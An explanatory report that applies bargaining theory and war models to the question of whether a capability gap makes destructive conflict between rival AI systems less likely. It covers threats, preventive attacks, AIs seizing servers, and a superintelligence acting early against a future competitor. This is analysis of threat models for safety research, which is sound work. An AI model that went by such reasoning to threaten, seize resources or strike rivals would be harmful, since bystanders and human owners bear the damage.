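# Does a capability gap between two AI systems make destructive conflict between them less likely?

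## What the question asks

Two AI systems with different goals may end up competing for computing hardware, energy, money or control over other machines. One may threaten or attack the other, and the fight may destroy much of what they were competing for and harm people who had no part in it. A capability gap is a difference in the two systems' general problem-solving ability. The question, which is still open, is whether a wide gap makes a destructive fight less likely than a narrow one. Nobody has measured this effect in advanced AI systems, so any answer has to rely on game theory, the record of conflict among states and among animals, bargaining experiments with people, and tests with today's language models.

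On 4 November 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where risks from AI are a major topic, asked a version of this question in a thread for beginners, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. The user started from an argument credited to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict involving AI. The argument is that resources help with almost any goal, so several AGIs may race for them and use threats to make each other hand them over. The user asked whether this could happen between two AGIs of different intelligence, whether there is a gap beyond which existential catastrophe becomes unlikely, and what shape the function has for "the probability of the threat being executed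 with respect to the intelligence gap". The user also asked whether anyone had already worked on this, but no reply survives.

A related question from the same user did get an answer. The user asked whether rational AGIs facing a social dilemma might still reach catastrophic outcomes after people solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human intentions. Greg Colbourn replied that such a catastrophe would itself be a failure of alignment, because relations among many humans and many AGIs also need aligning. That definition makes the question about capability gaps part of alignment but leaves it open, because two systems that each faithfully serve a different owner still have different goals.

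### Why rival systems might fight

The case for expecting rivalry rests on the claim that a system can usually achieve more of whatever it is pursuing if it has more energy, hardware and room to act. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, assumes this of open-ended goals, which a system can always satisfy further. A system with a limited goal, such as keeping one building at 20 degrees, runs out of uses for resources fairly soon. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence with any insatiable preference would rather share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because each one would take some of the resources and might threaten its survival.

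Mohseni infers an AI system's preferences from what it reliably does, as economists infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy. This is enough for bargaining theory, so describing what a system "prefers" requires no theory of its inner life.

Still, rivalry need not lead to destructive conflict. Firms compete for customers for decades without destroying each other's property. The argument from resources explains why two systems would both want the same data centre, but not whether they would fight over it, split it or trade for it.

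### Threats, fights and damage

The forum question is about the probability that a threat is carried out, but the underlying concern is the risk of catastrophe, and one can rise while the other falls. It helps to distinguish four quantities: the chance that one side makes a threat, the chance that it carries one out, the chance of any fight, and the expected damage.

An executed threat takes several steps. One side makes the threat, the target defies it, and the threatener then carries it out. So

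P(executed) = P(made) × P(defied, if made) × P(carried out, if defied).

In an invented example, two systems of similar ability threaten each other in 10% of their disputes. The target defies half of the threats, and the threatener carries out half of those, so threats are executed in 2.5% of disputes. If one system is instead far more capable, it might make threats in 60% of disputes, with the target defying only 5% of them and the stronger system carrying out every threat that is defied. Threats are then executed in 3% of disputes. The rate rises slightly, even though the target defies a much smaller share of threats, because the stronger system makes more threats and always follows through.

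Fights can also start without a threat. A system that expects to win easily may attack without warning, since a warning would give its target time to prepare. The rate of executed threats could then drop to zero while the number of attacks rises.

Conflict can also become more likely while the expected damage falls. A 1% chance of a fight that destroys half of everything in dispute means an average loss of 0.5%. A quick, lopsided fight that destroys 2% could be five times as likely and still mean an average loss of only 0.1%. Someone who cares about human survival would also measure the damage differently from either system, because most of the harm might fall on bystanders. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every agent involved than some other outcome they could have had. He notes that a conflict may be costly by human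 standards without being costly by the standards of the AGIs that fight it.

Peace may also be bad for the weaker party. Mohseni, writing about humans and AI rather than two AIs, points out that a bargain only has to give each party what it would get if bargaining failed. If the stronger party can make failure very unpleasant, the weaker one may willingly accept a peaceful agreement that leaves it worse off than if the two had never met. The same applies to a weaker AI and to any people who depend on it. A finding that wide gaps produce few fights would therefore be weak evidence that the results are good.

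### Why a settlement exists at any gap

Fighting wastes resources, so why would two agents that reason well ever choose it? Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard treatment of this puzzle for states, and Clifton's account of AGI conflict builds on it.

Suppose systems A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both do better by agreeing to a split that gives A more than 0.6 and B more than 0.2, which means A gets between 0.6 and 0.8. These splits are called the bargaining range.

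In general the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B), where the c's are the two costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of the costs. The balance of power, p, decides where the range lies and has no effect on how wide it is, until the range runs up against the edge of the prize:

| Chance that A wins | A's value for fighting | B's value for fighting | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
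| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.89 to 1 |

In the last row, B would do better to hand over everything than to resist, but only if B has something outside the prize to lose. If A will delete B either way, B loses nothing more by fighting, and even a 1% chance of winning is better than surrendering. A settlement is still possible in that case, but A has to leave B a little more than 0.01.

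Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There has to be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The prize has to be divisible, or the parties need a substitute for division such as side payments or a lottery. And neither side can enjoy gambling. This last condition matters more for AI systems than for heads of state. Fearon thinks leaders rarely enjoy a gamble that could lose them everything, but nothing guarantees that a trained system will be cautious. Clifton lists risk-seeking and spite among the conflict-prone preferences that AI training might produce by accident. If both sides value a share x at x squared, they are risk-seeking. With p still at 0.7 and costs still at 0.1 on the same scale of value, A now insists on more than 0.77 of the prize and B on more than 0.44. These demands add up to more than 1, so no settlement exists.

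The costs of fighting in the model are also relative to the stakes, as Fearon stresses. If the prize grows a hundredfold and the damage from fighting stays the same, costs of 0.1 shrink to 0.001, and at p = 0.7 the bargaining range runs from 0.699 to 0.701. A settlement still exists, but a very small error about each side's chance of winning is enough to miss it. Two AIs that dispute the long-term use of most of the world's energy might be in this position.

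If both sides know all the relevant facts and can bind themselves to a deal, some peaceful division is better for both than fighting, however unequal they are. A capability gap can therefore make conflict more or less likely only by affecting whatever stops them from finding or keeping such a deal.

### What stops a settlement

Fearon finds two main obstacles, and both reappear in the AI literature.

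Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight but the other does not. Suppose B has mistaken grounds for thinking that its chance of winning is 0.55 rather than 0.3. It then demands at least 0.45, while A still demands at least 0.6, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, no settlement is better than fighting for both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to at least 1 plus the total cost of fighting. Comparing notes may not correct the mistake, because a weak side gains by claiming to be strong, and its opponent knows this and gives the claim little weight. Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot cause the war. Something must also keep the two sides from sharing what they know, and the incentive to bluff does this.

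Fearon notes in passing that two perfectly rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate of who would win, so he counts a disagreement as rational only if it comes from different evidence. When two analysts disagree about the same facts because one copes better with complexity, he attributes the disagreement to bounded rationality and doesn't pursue it. But a capability gap is a difference in the ability to cope with complexity. The case Fearon set aside may therefore be the ordinary one between unequal AIs, with the less capable system misjudging its chances on evidence that the other reads correctly.

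A commitment problem arises when a settlement fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Clifton's example is a country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger soon. The neighbour would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing can enforce the promise, so the first country may attack while it still can. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to one cause, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. The *Instrumental Convergence* page describes an AI version, in which a young superintelligence acts prematurely because humans may build a competitor on a schedule it does not control. *Conflict*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, lists power shifts, information problems and disputes over things that cannot be divided as reasons why AI agents might fight rather than negotiate.

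Indivisible prizes, too, may be an obstacle only because the parties cannot commit to an agreement. They could draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, but Clifton notes that the loser has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result. Clifton adds a danger that Fearon does not treat, incompatible commitments, where each side has bound itself to a demand that the other has bound itself to refuse.

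Clifton takes seriously the possibility that very capable systems could overcome these obstacles. An AGI could let its counterpart examine a copy of it until the counterpart is satisfied about its intentions. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect each other in isolation and report only the information the bargain requires. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But he notes that these tools may arrive later than the ability to start a destructive conflict, that a system in a race may not want to spend time making itself transparent, and that some facts about a complex agent's willingness to fight may take too many resources to compute or verify.

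Clifton discusses how capable the systems are, not how far apart they are in capability. Two highly capable systems of equal ability might inspect copies of each other and be confident in what they find. If the gap is wide, the stronger system may understand the weaker one completely, while the weaker cannot tell an honest copy of the stronger from a doctored one. The gap would then remove the stronger system's ignorance but leave the weaker's in place, or make it worse. This is a conjecture, but it gives a reason to doubt that what holds for highly capable pairs also holds for unequal ones.

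### Capability is not power

The forum user asked about intelligence, but the bargaining range depends on p, the chance of winning, and on the losses from fighting. Several other factors determine how intelligence affects these two quantities.

A system's strength in a conflict depends on its resources as well as its ability. A very capable system on a few rented servers may lose to a less capable one that controls a national power grid. The number of copies also matters, since an AI can run as many as its hardware allows. As a crude model, suppose fighting strength is ability per copy times the number of copies. A system with twice the ability of its opponent but a quarter of the copies would then be half as strong.

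A formula that economists often use for contests turns strength into a chance of winning. If the sides bring strengths a and b to the fight, the first wins with probability

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. With m = 1 a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. With a larger m, small advantages count for more:

| Advantage in strength | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 4 |
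|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 59% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 94% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99.99% |

A two-to-one advantage may thus mean a fairly open contest or a near-certain win, depending on m. Nobody knows the right m for a fight between AI systems, and it probably varies with the kind of fight. If the winner is whoever first finds a fatal flaw in the other's software, a slight lead could be decisive. A long struggle over factories and supply lines might be closer to m = 1. With costs of 0.1 a side, a two-to-one advantage entitles the stronger party to between 57% and 77% of the prize when m = 1, and to at least 84% when m = 4. In the example with the copies, a high m would work against the cleverer system, which has only a 6% chance of winning when m = 4.

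The advantage of striking first can outweigh all of this. Suppose two equal systems have m = 4, and a surprise attack disables half of the victim's strength before it can respond. Whichever side strikes first has a two-to-one advantage and wins with probability 0.94. After costs, each side values striking first at 0.84. No division of a prize of 1 can give both of them that much, so the bargaining range is empty even though the capability gap is zero. Powell counts first-strike advantages among the commitment problems, since each side would gladly promise not to attack if the promise could hold.

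Vulnerability also matters, though it affects how much each side would lose in a fight more than who would win. A system that is nearly certain to lose may still be able to wreck a chip factory or corrupt years of data before it is defeated, and a stronger opponent has to take that loss into account. Mohseni's model treats these factors separately. It defines capability as how much of its goal an AI achieves per unit of resources, and uses other quantities for the AI's bargaining power (patience, speed, the ability to commit), its independence (how much of its productivity it would keep without humans), and what each side would lose if bargaining broke down. When the AI doesn't care about humans at all, its independence, not its capability, determines whether any division can leave both parties better off than they would be alone. Even an AI a thousand times more capable has to give humans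 something in return for their labour if it still needs it.

Mohseni's model uses capability directly in only one place, where it measures the harm humans can do as a fraction of what the AI could produce. A fixed amount of harm therefore matters less to a more capable AI. Mohseni also assumes that independence and bargaining power grow with capability, and acknowledges that the model does not show this. These assumptions may be less plausible for two AIs, since a less capable system might own the hardware that the more capable one runs on.

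### Two opposed intuitions

Scholars of international politics have argued for decades over whether equality or inequality between states keeps the peace, and the two positions apply almost unchanged to AI systems. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski held that preponderance, a large advantage for one side, is safer. The weaker side does not dare to attack, the stronger has no need to, and both are fairly sure how a war would end. At parity, when power is roughly equal, both can hope to win. Arnold Wolfers favored balance, arguing that a state facing an equal has to restrain itself, while one with a large advantage will be tempted to demand more.

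Both views are consistent with the bargaining range. Suppose A's chance of winning, p, rises from 0.7 to 0.9, while each side's costs stay at 0.1. The least B should accept falls from 0.2 to nothing, as Organski's view suggests, and the least A should accept rises from 0.6 to 0.8, as Wolfers's view suggests. Because the two changes are equal, the range shifts but keeps its width. If A demanded 85% of the prize at p = 0.7, B would fight, because it expects 0.2 from fighting and the deal leaves it 0.15. At p = 0.9, B would accept the same demand. Whether a wider gap brings more fights or fewer therefore depends on whether A's demands grow faster than B's willingness to resist shrinks. Bargaining models with a fixed gap are meant to answer that question.

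## Bargaining models in which the gap is fixed

The simplest bargaining models represent a fixed capability gap by p, the probability that a given side would win a fight. For each value of p, they predict how often two sides that bargain as well as they can will still fight. Comparing results across values of p shows the effect of a wider gap. Two fully informed sides that can keep their promises would always settle, so the models assume that one side lacks some information, usually how much the other would lose by fighting.

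### How uncertainty about costs starts a fight

Suppose A and B are equally strong, so p = 0.5, and the prize is worth 1. A fight would do A harm worth 0.2. The harm to B is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only B knows it. For an AI system, the harm might depend on whether it keeps a backup copy out of reach, or on how much it values work that a fight would interrupt, and a rival may have no way to check either. If A demands a share x, B can accept the remaining 1 − x or fight, which it expects to be worth 0.5 minus the harm. B gives in if the harm is at least x − 0.5 and fights if it is less.

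Every possible B accepts a demand of 0.5. If A demands 0.9, B accepts with probability 0.6. Otherwise they fight, and A can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. On average, A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, compared with 0.5 from the safe demand. Demands of 0.8 and 1 both average 0.65, so A does best by demanding 0.9, even though this carries a 40% risk of war.

Some of these fights are wasteful. If B's cost is 0.3, it would have accepted any demand up to 0.8, and A would much rather have 0.8 than the 0.3 it expects from fighting. But A cannot tell whether B's cost is 0.3 or 0.5, and with a cost of 0.5 B would have accepted 0.9. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. This example shows that they can also begin when both sides agree exactly on who is likely to win.

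B could announce its cost, but A would have to treat the announcement as a possible bluff. Fearon proves that adding an announcement stage to the game changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random.

### When power makes no difference

The example is a case of Fearon's ultimatum game. A imposes a new division instead of asking for one, and B must either accept it or go to war to reverse it. Two AI systems could get into this position if one moved copies of itself onto disputed servers and changed the passwords.

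A's best demand is p plus some margin d. The margin solves

h(d) / (1 − H(d)) = 1 / (d + c(A)).

Here H(d) is the chance that B's cost is below d, which is also the chance that B fights, and h(d) is the density of B's costs at d. The left side measures how quickly the risk of war grows if A demands slightly more. On the right, d + c(A) is what A loses if the demand leads to a fight instead of a concession. The power balance p does not appear in the equation. If A becomes stronger by 0.1, B becomes willing to give up another 0.1, A demands another 0.1, and the risk of war stays the same. Political scientists sometimes call this result neutrality. In a 1992 conference paper, Fearon had already described the probability of war as "completely insensitive" to the distribution of power.

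In the example the equation becomes 1/(1 − d) = 1/(d + 0.2), which gives d = 0.4. A's demand reaches the whole prize when p is 0.6 and cannot grow after that. B's prospects in a fight keep getting worse as p rises further, so the risk of war is then 1 − p. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of university lecture notes on the game, derives the general rule for uniform costs. The risk is ½(1 − c(A)) until p reaches ½(1 + c(A)), and 1 − p afterwards. The figures in the table were calculated for this report from that rule.

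| Demander's chance of winning | Share it demands | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1% |

Organski's view that preponderance is safe therefore holds in this game only when the gap is large and the stronger side makes the demand. If the weaker side makes it, the risk stays at 40% even when that side has a 1% chance of winning. A side that weak demands 0.41 of the prize, hoping that its opponent, which would almost certainly win, would rather give that up than bear the losses of a fight. If each side were equally likely to make the demand, the risk would be 40% at parity, 25% at nine to one and about 20% at ninety-nine to one.

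The safe region also depends on fighting being very damaging relative to the prize. In the example, the average damage to B is worth half the prize. If the prize is ten times as valuable but the damage to each side is unchanged, the margin shrinks to 0.04 and the demand doesn't reach the whole prize until p = 0.96. The risk of war is still 40% at p = 0.9, and it is 10% rather than 1% at p = 0.99. So when two systems dispute something worth far more than the damage from a fight, the size of the gap doesn't change the risk over nearly its whole range, and only an overwhelming advantage makes war less likely.

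The result also depends on A adjusting its demand to its strength. Suppose A always demands 0.8, because its operator told it to or its training fixed the demand. The risk is then 30% at p = 0.5, 10% at p = 0.7 and zero from p = 0.8 upwards, so widening the gap in A's favour eliminates the risk well before the gap becomes overwhelming. In Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's model of war, domestic politics sets each state's demand, and they also found war least likely when power is uneven.

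### Power and what each side already holds

In the ultimatum game, A's holdings before the crisis don't matter, because A can take what it wants and leave B to decide whether to go to war. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) removes that option. In its model, two states hold shares q and 1 − q of a territory and take turns proposing a new division. The side that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counteroffer, or attack. The old division, which Powell calls the status quo, stays in force until they agree or fight. Both states know p, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting.

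A side that expects to do better under the status quo than by fighting cannot credibly threaten to attack, so its opponent can refuse its demands for more. Powell calls such a side satisfied, and a side that would rather fight than keep its present share dissatisfied. If the two sides agree about p, they cannot both be dissatisfied, because their present shares add up to 1 and their expected payoffs from a costly fight add up to less than 1. This proof fails if both are optimistic enough about their own chances.

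When one side may be dissatisfied, the satisfied side decides how much to give up to avoid an attack. The dissatisfied side then accepts or attacks. It never makes a counteroffer, because haggling would only prolong an arrangement it likes less than war. For the same reason, which side makes the first offer has essentially no effect on the risk of war.

Take a stronger side A with p = 0.7 that holds only half of the territory, and let both costs again be anything from 0 to 1. A prefers fighting to its present share if its cost is below 0.2, so B faces a 20% risk of attack if it offers nothing. A B whose own cost is below 0.6 accepts that risk and gives up nothing. A B with a cost of 0.8 hands over 0.1 of the territory, which halves the risk to 10%. Averaged over all of B's possible costs, war has a probability of 16%. Powell's general formula is

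P(war) = |p − q| − |p − q|²,

as long as the mismatch |p − q| is at most one half. Beyond that the risk stays at 25%. The formula is Powell's, and the percentages in the table are new arithmetic from it.

| A's chance of winning | A holds half | A holds 0.9 | A's share equals its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 25% | 8% | 0% |

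In this model, therefore, the size of the gap alone does not determine the risk of conflict. Two equally strong systems are in danger if one holds nine tenths of the hardware, and a very unequal pair is safe if the stronger already holds nearly all of it. A wider gap steadily raises the risk only when the two start with equal shares. If the shares are unknown, so that q is equally likely to have any value, the average risk is 17% at parity and 19% at p = 0.9, and it approaches 21% as A becomes certain to win. In practice, stronger systems probably hold more, which would shrink or reverse this small increase.

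The worrying case here is a system whose abilities have outgrown its resources, such as a newly trained AI that could beat an established rival but controls almost nothing. When the stakes are higher, smaller mismatches become risky. If the costs of conflict are a tenth as large relative to the prize, a mismatch of 0.02 produces the same 16% risk as a mismatch of 0.2 did before, and the risk reaches its ceiling at 0.05.

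The 25% ceiling depends on the assumption about costs, but Powell shows that the zero at p = q holds for any distribution of costs, as long as neither state is risk-seeking. He also points out that most statistical studies of power and war leave out the status quo, which may help explain why their findings conflict. His model has only two states, gives no advantage to the side that strikes first, and assumes that gaining territory doesn't make a state stronger. The last assumption fits AI systems badly, because gaining the disputed hardware would make a system stronger.

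### When extra resources are worth less and less

In the ultimatum game, the capability gap doesn't change the chance of conflict because B's greater willingness to yield exactly offsets A's larger demands. The two effects may not cancel if an extra share of the prize is worth more to one side than to the other.

This happens when resources have diminishing returns, as they would for a system that needs some hardware badly and a great deal more only slightly. Economists call an agent with such preferences risk-averse, because it prefers a certain half of the prize to an even chance of everything or nothing. Suppose both sides value a share s at the square root of s, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. If the other assumptions of the ultimatum game stay as they were, new calculations give these results:

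| Demander's chance of winning | Share it demands | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0% |

A strong demander now takes no risk. At p = 0.9, B can expect at most 0.1 from a fight, and with these preferences 1% of the prize is worth 0.1 to B. A can therefore guarantee peace by giving up the last 1%, which is worth very little to A. A weak demander has so little to begin with that it is worth risking a fight for a larger share. The risk therefore falls as the gap widens in the demander's favour and rises as it widens against the demander.

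Other curves give different numbers, but part of the pattern is general. Strengthening a demander that would otherwise get less than half of the prize makes war less likely if the two sides value resources in the same way and high costs of fighting are at least as common as low ones. Any extra share is worth more to that demander than to its opponent, so its gains from a peaceful deal grow faster than its gains from fighting, and it becomes more careful. If the demander already gets more than half, strengthening it can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on the curve.

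AI systems may not have such preferences. A system that wants as many copies of something as possible might value the thousandth server as highly as the first, and then the square-root case would not apply to it.

### Unequal fights can be more frequent and cheaper

So far the cost of a fight has been the same at every p. In a real contest, the two sides also choose how hard to fight, and a side with almost no chance of winning has little reason to put in much effort.

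Let A have a force multiplier θ, so that one unit of A's effort counts for as much as θ units of B's. If they spend efforts e(A) and e(B), A wins with probability

p = θe(A) / (θe(A) + e(B)).

Each side chooses the effort that maximizes its expected net gain. In equilibrium, both sides exert the same effort, A wins with probability p = θ/(1 + θ), and their combined effort uses up a share 2p(1 − p) of the prize's value. That share is 50% at parity, 18% at nine to one, and 2% at ninety-nine to one. After subtracting its own effort, A expects a fight to yield p² of the prize, and B expects (1 − p)².

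Now put this contest into the ultimatum game and keep the old costs on top, 0.2 for the demander and anything from 0 to 1 for the target. If p is the demander's chance of winning, the risk of war is

½(p² + (1 − p)² − 0.2),

as long as the demand is less than the whole prize. This expression is smallest at p = 0.5. Equal sides have the most to lose by fighting, because they would burn half of what they are fighting over, so a demander at parity asks for less beyond what B would surely accept. As the fight becomes more lopsided it also becomes cheaper, and the demander takes more chances. The model supports Wolfers's view that balance restrains both sides, even though both value resources in strict proportion. Neutrality therefore needs more than risk-neutral bargainers.

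But the support is weaker than it looks, because the demand reaches the whole prize at p = 0.6, when A's multiplier is only 1.5. Beyond that point the risk is (1 − p)², which falls quickly as p rises. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Share of the prize burnt in a fight | Risk of war if the stronger side demands | Risk of war if the weaker side demands | Average share burnt per dispute if the weaker side demands |
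|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 16% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 9% | 19% | 8.0% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 1% | 31% | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.01% | 39% | 0.8% |

When the stronger side makes the demand, parity is safer than a slight advantage but more dangerous than a large one. Parity is safest only if the weaker side makes the demand.

The last two columns show that the frequency of fights is a poor guide to the damage. If the weaker side makes the demand, a fight is twice as likely at nine to one as at parity, but effort consumes a smaller share of the prize on average. At ninety-nine to one, fights are more than two and a half times as common as at parity, but effort consumes about a tenth as much.

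Counting the fixed costs changes the comparison again. When they are added to effort, the average loss per dispute rises from about 12% of the prize at parity to 17% at nine to one, so frequency and total loss now rise together. The answer depends on whether most of the damage comes from the effort the two sides put into the fight or from their fighting at all. Two systems that build weapons for months before one of them loses are close to the effort case. If the damage comes from the panic and shutdowns that follow any attack, even a quick and easy victory does a lot of harm.

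Neither total includes everything that people might care about. When the stronger system wins, the loser's share of the prize passes to the winner, which counts in the model as a transfer, not as damage. If a hospital or a government relies on the losing system, that system's users lose a great deal even though the damage in the model is close to zero.

### When both sides can make claims

In the ultimatum game only one side can start a conflict, but in other models both sides can press a claim at the same time. *Jihad over Centuries* (Kubo and Tsuda, 2026) uses such a model to explain why Islamist violence in West Africa today is concentrated where pre-colonial Islamic states were too outgunned to offer much resistance to European armies.

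The two players are a colonizer, which starts with 0.3 of the territory, and an Islamic state, which has the other 0.7. Each decides whether to claim a larger share without knowing how much making a claim would reduce the other's payoff. If only one makes a claim, the other can concede or fight, and the claimant's chance of winning a fight rises by 0.2. A claimant demands the most that an opponent who has made no claim would concede without fighting, so the two fight only when both make claims at once. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and territory has diminishing returns.

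In the simulation, the risk of war rises as the colonizer goes from weaker than the Islamic state to moderately stronger, then drops sharply once the colonizer's advantage is large. The chance that the colonizer makes a claim and the Islamic state gives way rises throughout.

Kubo and Tsuda's game has two rounds, but a single round with the same parameters shows why the risk falls. In a new calculation from their equations, the colonizer and the Islamic state fight 8% of the time when they are equally strong, 5% when the colonizer's relative strength is 0.7, and 1% when it is 0.8. Fights become rarer because the Islamic state, the weaker side, becomes less likely to make a claim. Its chance of making one falls from 19% to 3% over this range, while the colonizer's rises from 44% to 51%.

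That peace may not last. If the Islamic state concedes in the first round, war in the second round is much more likely after a large asymmetry than after a moderate one, even though neither side's strength has changed. A side that has already surrendered most of its territory has little left to lose by making a claim of its own. In a model that covers only one dispute, the concession would look like a success because any later war would be left out.

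This is one simulation with one set of parameters, meant to show that rational bargaining could produce a pattern already found in the historical data. It shows that a rise followed by a fall is possible, but gives no reason to expect the turning point at any particular gap between AI systems.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

The one-sided models all assume that a particular side makes the demand, without explaining why, and this assumption often determines whether a larger gap raises or lowers the risk of conflict. A more capable system may be quicker to spot and act on an opportunity, in which case the stronger side would make the demand and large gaps would be relatively safe. But a system with few resources has more reason to challenge the existing division, so the weaker side might make the demand instead. If a coin toss decides who makes it, the risk in the plain ultimatum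 game falls from 40% at parity to 25% at nine to one. In the contest with effort, the risk rises slightly over the same range, from 15% to 16%, and reaches about 20% at ninety-nine to one.

Existing holdings matter only if they are hard to take without a fight. Powell attributes the difference between his result and Fearon's to this condition. In Fearon's game, one side can create a new status quo and leave the other to start the war, while in Powell's, any forcible change is itself an act of war. Which game fits a pair of AI systems depends on what they are competing for. A system can occupy a network account or an unguarded server before its rival responds, but it can hardly take over a power station that its rival's owners guard without an attack. Disputes over easily seized assets may therefore be dangerous at parity even when both sides began with fair shares, because each could gain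 by seizing the assets first and leaving the other to decide whether to fight.

The models also unrealistically hold the costs of fighting fixed as power changes. A stronger side would probably suffer less in a fight and inflict more. Suppose the demander's cost is 0.4 times the opponent's chance of winning, and the target's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to twice the demander's chance of winning. At parity, these costs match the original example, in which the risk of war is 40%. By a new calculation, a demander with a 30% chance of winning causes war only 27% of the time, and one with a 10% chance never risks a fight, so weak demanders no longer pose the persistent danger they do when costs are fixed.

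With costs as large as these, a strong demander ends up demanding the whole prize, and the risk falls to 6% at p = 0.9. If all costs are a hundredth as large, it never demands that much, and the risk rises to 49%. A large advantage leads the stronger side to demand more, and only the limit on how much it can demand keeps the risk down. Powell considers the same change in his own model, where the risk remains zero when holdings match power but otherwise depends on exactly how costs vary.

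All of these models assume that the two sides agree on p, which is doubtful when they differ in ability. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* also solves a version of the ultimatum game in which each side knows only its own estimate of its chances. The demander treats its opponent's estimate as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, however strong the demander is. With a cost of 0.2, the notes' formula gives a 43% risk of war if the demander puts its own chance of winning at 0.5, and 50% if it puts it at 0.7 or more. The risk rises because a stronger demander asks for more, while its opponent is no more willing to yield. The assumption is extreme, because even a poor judge of strength should notice an enormous disadvantage. But the result shows that a wide gap prevents war in the ultimatum game only if the weaker system recognises how weak it is.

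A capability gap could also change how much the demander knows about the target's cost of fighting, which the models hold constant as p varies. If B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the demander risks war only when the width of that range exceeds the demander's own cost plus the lowest cost B might have. In the original example, the range ran from 0 to 1, so its width of 1 exceeded 0.2 + 0, and war had a 40% chance. If a more capable A can establish that B's cost lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the width of 0.2 is less than 0.2 + 0.3. A then demands the most that every B in that range would accept, and there is no war at any p. A less capable demander can't narrow the range this way and still has to guess B's cost.

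## Bargaining models in which the gap is changing

The capability gap between two AI systems may change. For example, one system may know that the other could soon get a better training run or a large delivery of chips. A system that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight, because its rival cannot commit to keeping its demands moderate after growing stronger. Models with a fixed gap leave this reason out. An attack made for this reason is called a preventive attack.

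### Why the side that is falling behind attacks

Suppose A and B dispute a group of data centres that produce output worth 1 in each of two periods. B's chance of winning a fight rises from p1 in the first period to p2 in the second. Whoever wins a fight in the first period keeps the output of both periods. Suppose also, for now, that fighting destroys nothing.

If A attacks at once, it expects 2(1 − p1). If it waits, the most B can offer it is the whole of the first period's output, worth 1. In the second period B can get p2 by fighting and won't accept less, so A keeps at most 1 − p2. A therefore attacks if 2(1 − p1) is greater than 2 − p2, which simplifies to

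p2 > 2 × p1.

If B's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8, A expects 1.4 from attacking and at most 1.2 from waiting, so it attacks. If B's chance rises only to 0.5, A can get up to 1.5 by waiting, so B can prevent the attack by offering A enough.

If fighting destroys 5% of all output, the war in the first case is wasteful. A then expects 1.33 from an immediate fight and B expects 0.57. Both would do better if A took all of the first period's output and 0.4 of the second's, which would give A 1.4 and B 0.6. But in the second period B can expect 0.76 from fighting, so it has no reason to accept 0.6. A foresees this and attacks in the first period.

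If fighting destroys a fraction w of everything, the rule becomes that A attacks when p2 > 2 × p1 + 2w/(1 − w). The rise from p1 = 0.3 to p2 = 0.8 then leads to war only if w is below about 9%. This assumes that A sets the terms in the second period and keeps whatever is saved by not fighting. If B sets them, A gets less from waiting, so the same rise leads to war whenever w is below about 17%.

### Longer horizons and slower shifts

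The two-period model is a special case because the first period contains half of everything at stake. When more periods follow the shift, what B can concede while it is still weak is a smaller share of the total. The table assumes that B's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and then jumps, and it shows how high the later chance can be before A attacks. The figures are new calculations and assume that A sets the terms in every period.

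| Number of periods | Fighting destroys nothing | Fighting destroys 10% | Fighting destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.82 | no attack at any level |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No end, very patient sides | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

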